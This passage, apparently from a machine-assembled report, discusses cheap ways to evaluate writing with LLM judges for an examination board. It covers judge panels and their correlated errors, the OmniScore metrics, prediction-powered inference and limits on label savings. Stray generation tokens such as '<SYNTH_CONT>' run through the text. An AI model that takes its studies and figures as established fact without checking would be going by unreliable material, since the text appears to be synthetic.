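| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 | 0.817 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 | 0.839 |
| Panel of the three small models | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 | 0.845 |

The panel beat GPT-4 at between a seventh and an eighth of the cost, and the paper became a standard citation in arguments for panels. But most of the improvement came from dropping GPT-4, since Haiku alone was only 0.006 behind the panel on average. GPT-4 did badly partly because of its prompt. Telling it not to overthink raised its kappa on Natural Questions from 0.627 to 0.725.

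There is better evidence that a panel evens out individual judges' preferences. Verga and colleagues compared the accuracy each judge assigned to several chatbots with the accuracy people assigned. On harder HotpotQA questions, the standard deviation of the differences was 2.2 for the panel and 6.1 for GPT-3.5 alone. A panel may therefore be worth using to compare chatbots from different companies, even if it barely improves the average verdict.

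Voting can correct an error only if most of the panel gets that case right. If $K$ judges have the same error rate and their errors have an average correlation of $\bar\rho$, the variance formula that Laddha and colleagues use implies that the panel is worth

$$K_{\text{eff}} = \frac{K}{1+(K-1)\bar\rho}$$

independent votes. Without any correlation, 32 judges are worth 32 votes. With a correlation of 0.48, they are worth two.

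Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that real judges are close to the second case. Their 32 models judged how two statements relate, such as whether the second follows from the first, on datasets where many people had labelled each item. Measured by whether its verdicts were right, the panel was worth 2.0 to 2.2 independent votes, depending on the dataset. At matching the mix of labels that people gave, it did as well as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people, and they estimate that adding any number of similar judges would raise this only to between 2.4 and 4.0.

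This helps explain why Laddha and colleagues gained almost nothing from voting, which they attribute to mistakes their best judges shared. A panel of three also needs three times as many model calls as a single judge.

Replacing some of the most accurate judges in a panel with less accurate ones can make the panel more accurate. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two of them. The models they removed ranked between first and sixth, while the replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd. The new panels had more varied errors and were 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points more accurate. The same approach worked on a set of toxicity judgments. But the gain is small, finding the right replacements requires human labels, and none of the tests involved scoring writing quality.

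Cong and colleagues' data on summaries do concern quality, though they didn't test voting. Their 17 models together produced a very stable ranking of the summaries, with a reliability of 0.95 (1 would mean no measurement noise), compared with 0.86 for the eight human raters. The two rankings had a Pearson correlation of only 0.37. The standard correction for noise gives

$$\frac{0.372}{\sqrt{0.948 \times 0.859}} \approx 0.41 .$$

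So even a much larger panel of similar models would probably come little closer to the crowd workers' ratings, because the remaining gap reflects consistent differences between the two groups, which averaging doesn't remove. The study's comparison with expert raters showed that some of that gap comes from the crowd workers rather than the models.

Small judges may share some errors, such as a preference for long answers. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested fifteen judges and found this preference strong in cheap models and absent in the leading ones. A panel of cheap models would probably keep the bias, while one large model might avoid it.

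### Metrics that score without writing anything

The cheapest evaluators are learned metrics, which are models trained to turn a text directly into a score. They have long been common in translation, where metrics such as COMET can match human judgments well. Alam and colleagues tried to extend this approach to several tasks with OmniScore, a family of models with under a billion parameters each. They trained the models on GPT-4.1's scores for about 564,000 texts in 107 languages, including Swahili. Each model scores a text from 1 to 5 on informativeness, clarity, plausibility and faithfulness.

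The most accurate OmniScore model, called mxbai-large after the model it builds on, has 335 million parameters and scores 1,000 texts in about three seconds, while Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite takes 312. Scoring 100,000 texts with mxbai-large would take five and a half minutes and cost about $3. A version with 32 million parameters is ten times faster and almost as accurate. Because their parameters are fixed and they don't sample randomly, OmniScore models always give the same text the same score.

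Two people rated each of 8,617 test items in Arabic, Assamese, Bengali, English, Hindi and Nepali. Alam and colleagues report that mxbai-large was off by 0.78 points on average, compared with 1.01 for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, and conclude that small models can provide reliable scores. This is hard to accept because the human scores average 4.33 out of 5, so an evaluator that gave every item a 5 would be off by only 0.67 points on average (5 minus 4.33). The last column of the table shows this calculation for each task.

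| Task | OmniScore (mxbai-large) | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | Always giving a 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Paraphrases | 0.86 | 1.09 | 1.16 |
| Answers to questions | 0.66 | 1.15 | 0.60 |
| Summaries | 1.09 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Translations | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| All items | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.67 |

Using the human averages in the paper's tables, always giving a 5 would beat both OmniScore and Gemini on every task except paraphrasing. The paper's text gives lower human averages. With those, always giving a 5 would be off by about 0.9 overall, which is worse than OmniScore but still better than Gemini. OmniScore could still be useful, since it might rank texts well while scoring them too low. A correlation with the human scores would show whether it does, but the main results don't include one.

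The large error on summaries probably arose because OmniScore learned from much lower scores than the ones used to test it. GPT-4.1 gave the training summaries an average of 1.62 for informativeness, while people gave the test summaries 4.24. Alam and colleagues attribute the difference to how they assembled and annotated the two sets. They also found that GPT-4.1 and people agreed closely on a separate sample.

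For the examination board, a more basic problem is that OmniScore always scores the same four qualities and doesn't take a rubric. Some versions can read only 512 or 1,024 tokens, which may be too short for an essay and its source text. No one rated any Swahili items, so its accuracy in Swahili is unknown. A metric of this kind is better suited to sorting very large collections of text than to marking. It could also be used to choose among many chatbot outputs, as with M-Prometheus.

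### Combining cheap scores with a few human ones

A board may want to know the average standard of its essays, for instance to compare two years, without having teachers mark all of them. It can average the evaluator's scores and correct that average using a small sample marked by teachers. This method is called prediction-powered inference.

Suppose an evaluator marks 10,000 essays and gives them an average of 3.8. Teachers mark a random 200 of them, and their marks are 0.5 points lower than the evaluator's on average. The corrected estimate for all the essays is 3.3. With human scores $x$ and evaluator scores $y$, for $N$ texts without human scores and $n$ with them, the estimate is

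$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(x_j-y_j) .$$

The correction removes any systematic error on average, however harsh or lenient the evaluator is. But if the evaluator's scores have little to do with the human ones, the differences vary so much that the estimate can be less precise than the teachers' marks alone. A weight $w$ on the evaluator's part solves this:

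$$\hat\theta_w = \bar x + w\,(\bar y_{\text{unrated}}-\bar y_{\text{rated}}) .$$

This version starts from the teachers' average, $\bar x$. If the evaluator's scores suggest that the teachers happened to get weaker essays than the rest, it raises the estimate. If the evaluator is useless, the best weight for this adjustment is zero, and the estimate stays at the teachers' average.

With the best weight and many unrated texts, the variance falls by the square of the Pearson correlation $\rho$ between the evaluator's scores and the human ones. The board can therefore reach the same precision with that much less human marking:

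| Correlation | Human marks saved | 200 human marks are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9% | 220 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 267 |
| 0.7 | 49% | 392 |
| 0.8 | 64% | 556 |

The correlations of 0.47 to 0.56 that Sunkavalli found for Portuguese school essays would save between 22% and 31%. The saving depends only on the correlation, so a harsh small evaluator is as useful as a well-calibrated large one with the same correlation. An evaluator that gave every text a 5 would save nothing, even if its average error were small.

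The saving is smaller if people rate a substantial share of the texts. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) gives the gain in effective sample size as

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2(1-n/M)} ,$$

where $M$ is the total number of texts, rated or not. With a correlation of 0.8 and 200 human marks for 1,000 essays, the marks are worth about 410 instead of 556. The paper recommends a squared correlation of at least 0.4, which gives a gain of about 1.5 times. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) works through a more favourable case, with a squared correlation of 0.7 and 2,000 texts scored by an LLM. By the formula above, the 65 human ratings it calls for are worth 200.

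The evaluator doesn't have to score everything either. With 500 human marks, scoring 5,000 essays achieves 90% of the maximum reduction in variance. At GPT-4 Turbo's 2024 prices, scoring those 5,000 would cost $120, compared with $2,400 for all 100,000, so an expensive evaluator could be worth its price if its scores correlate better with the teachers' marks.

*Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) uses this approach to measure how many of a search engine's top four results are relevant. Adding judgments from Claude 3 Sonnet to 30 human annotations reduced the standard error from 4.45 to 3.50, which would otherwise take about 48 human annotations. In a production system at Amazon, the same method was used with 100 human labels to choose the best of three versions, and a later test on customers confirmed the ranking.

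### When the saving can't exceed half

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that a judge giving right-or-wrong scores can save at most half of the human labels if it agrees with the true verdicts no more often than the model under test answers correctly. This holds however many texts the judge scores, because the squared correlation between its verdicts and the true ones can't exceed 0.5. The three also proved that no other unbiased method can do better with the same kind of data.

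A high agreement rate doesn't help, because a good model makes few mistakes for the judge to find. Suppose a chatbot answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and three judges each agree with the truth on 90 of the answers. The savings follow from the correlation formula:

| Judge | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected | Agreement | Human labels saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 of 10 | 0 of 90 | 90% | 0% |
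| Errs equally in both directions | 5 of 10 | 5 of 90 | 90% | 20% |
| Errs only by being too strict | 10 of 10 | 10 of 90 | 90% | 44% |

All three have the same agreement rate, but only the strict judge comes close to the limit. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) also finds that corrected LLM verdicts have the greatest advantage over human labels alone when about half of the answers are right.

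Dorner and colleagues used real verdicts on MMLU and MT-Bench to calculate the best possible saving. It was below half except when leading models judged Llama-2-7B, a much weaker model. Using the judge's probabilities instead of plain verdicts increased the saving somewhat, to slightly above half for one other model weaker than the judge. These judges date from 2024, but the limit depends on how the judge compares with the tested model, so better judges don't remove it if the tested models also improve.

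The limit doesn't apply when judging is substantially easier than answering, as when the judge has an answer key. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model under test, a set of human labels can be worth up to four times as many labels, instead of twice as many. A small specialised evaluator may also be useful here, if it has enough training data to judge better than the tested model answers.

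Without human labels, a weaker judge can reverse a ranking. Suppose the judge marks answers against its own, and a chatbot correctly answers every question the judge does, plus some the judge gets wrong. The judge then counts those extra correct answers as errors. Dorner and colleagues reproduced this by correcting some of Claude's wrong answers and having GPT-4 judge the results. The more answers they corrected, the lower GPT-4 ranked the corrected versions.

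This theorem doesn't cover school essays, because their marks aren't right or wrong and the evaluator isn't being compared with the pupils. The general rule about the squared correlation still applies, so a board can estimate its saving from a small sample of its own essays.

The sample has to be random. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most of these methods assume that earlier results didn't influence which cases people rated. If a board sends teachers only the essays its evaluator is unsure about, it can't simply use their marks for the correction. It needs a separate random sample or a method designed for selective sampling. Someone comparing several chatbots also needs human labels for each one, since *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that a correction may not hold equally well for every model.

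Finally, the correction improves only the estimate of an average. The board could use it to find that this year's Swahili essays were half a point better on average than last year's, with fewer teachers' marks than before, but a pupil whose essay the evaluator scored wrongly would still have the wrong mark.
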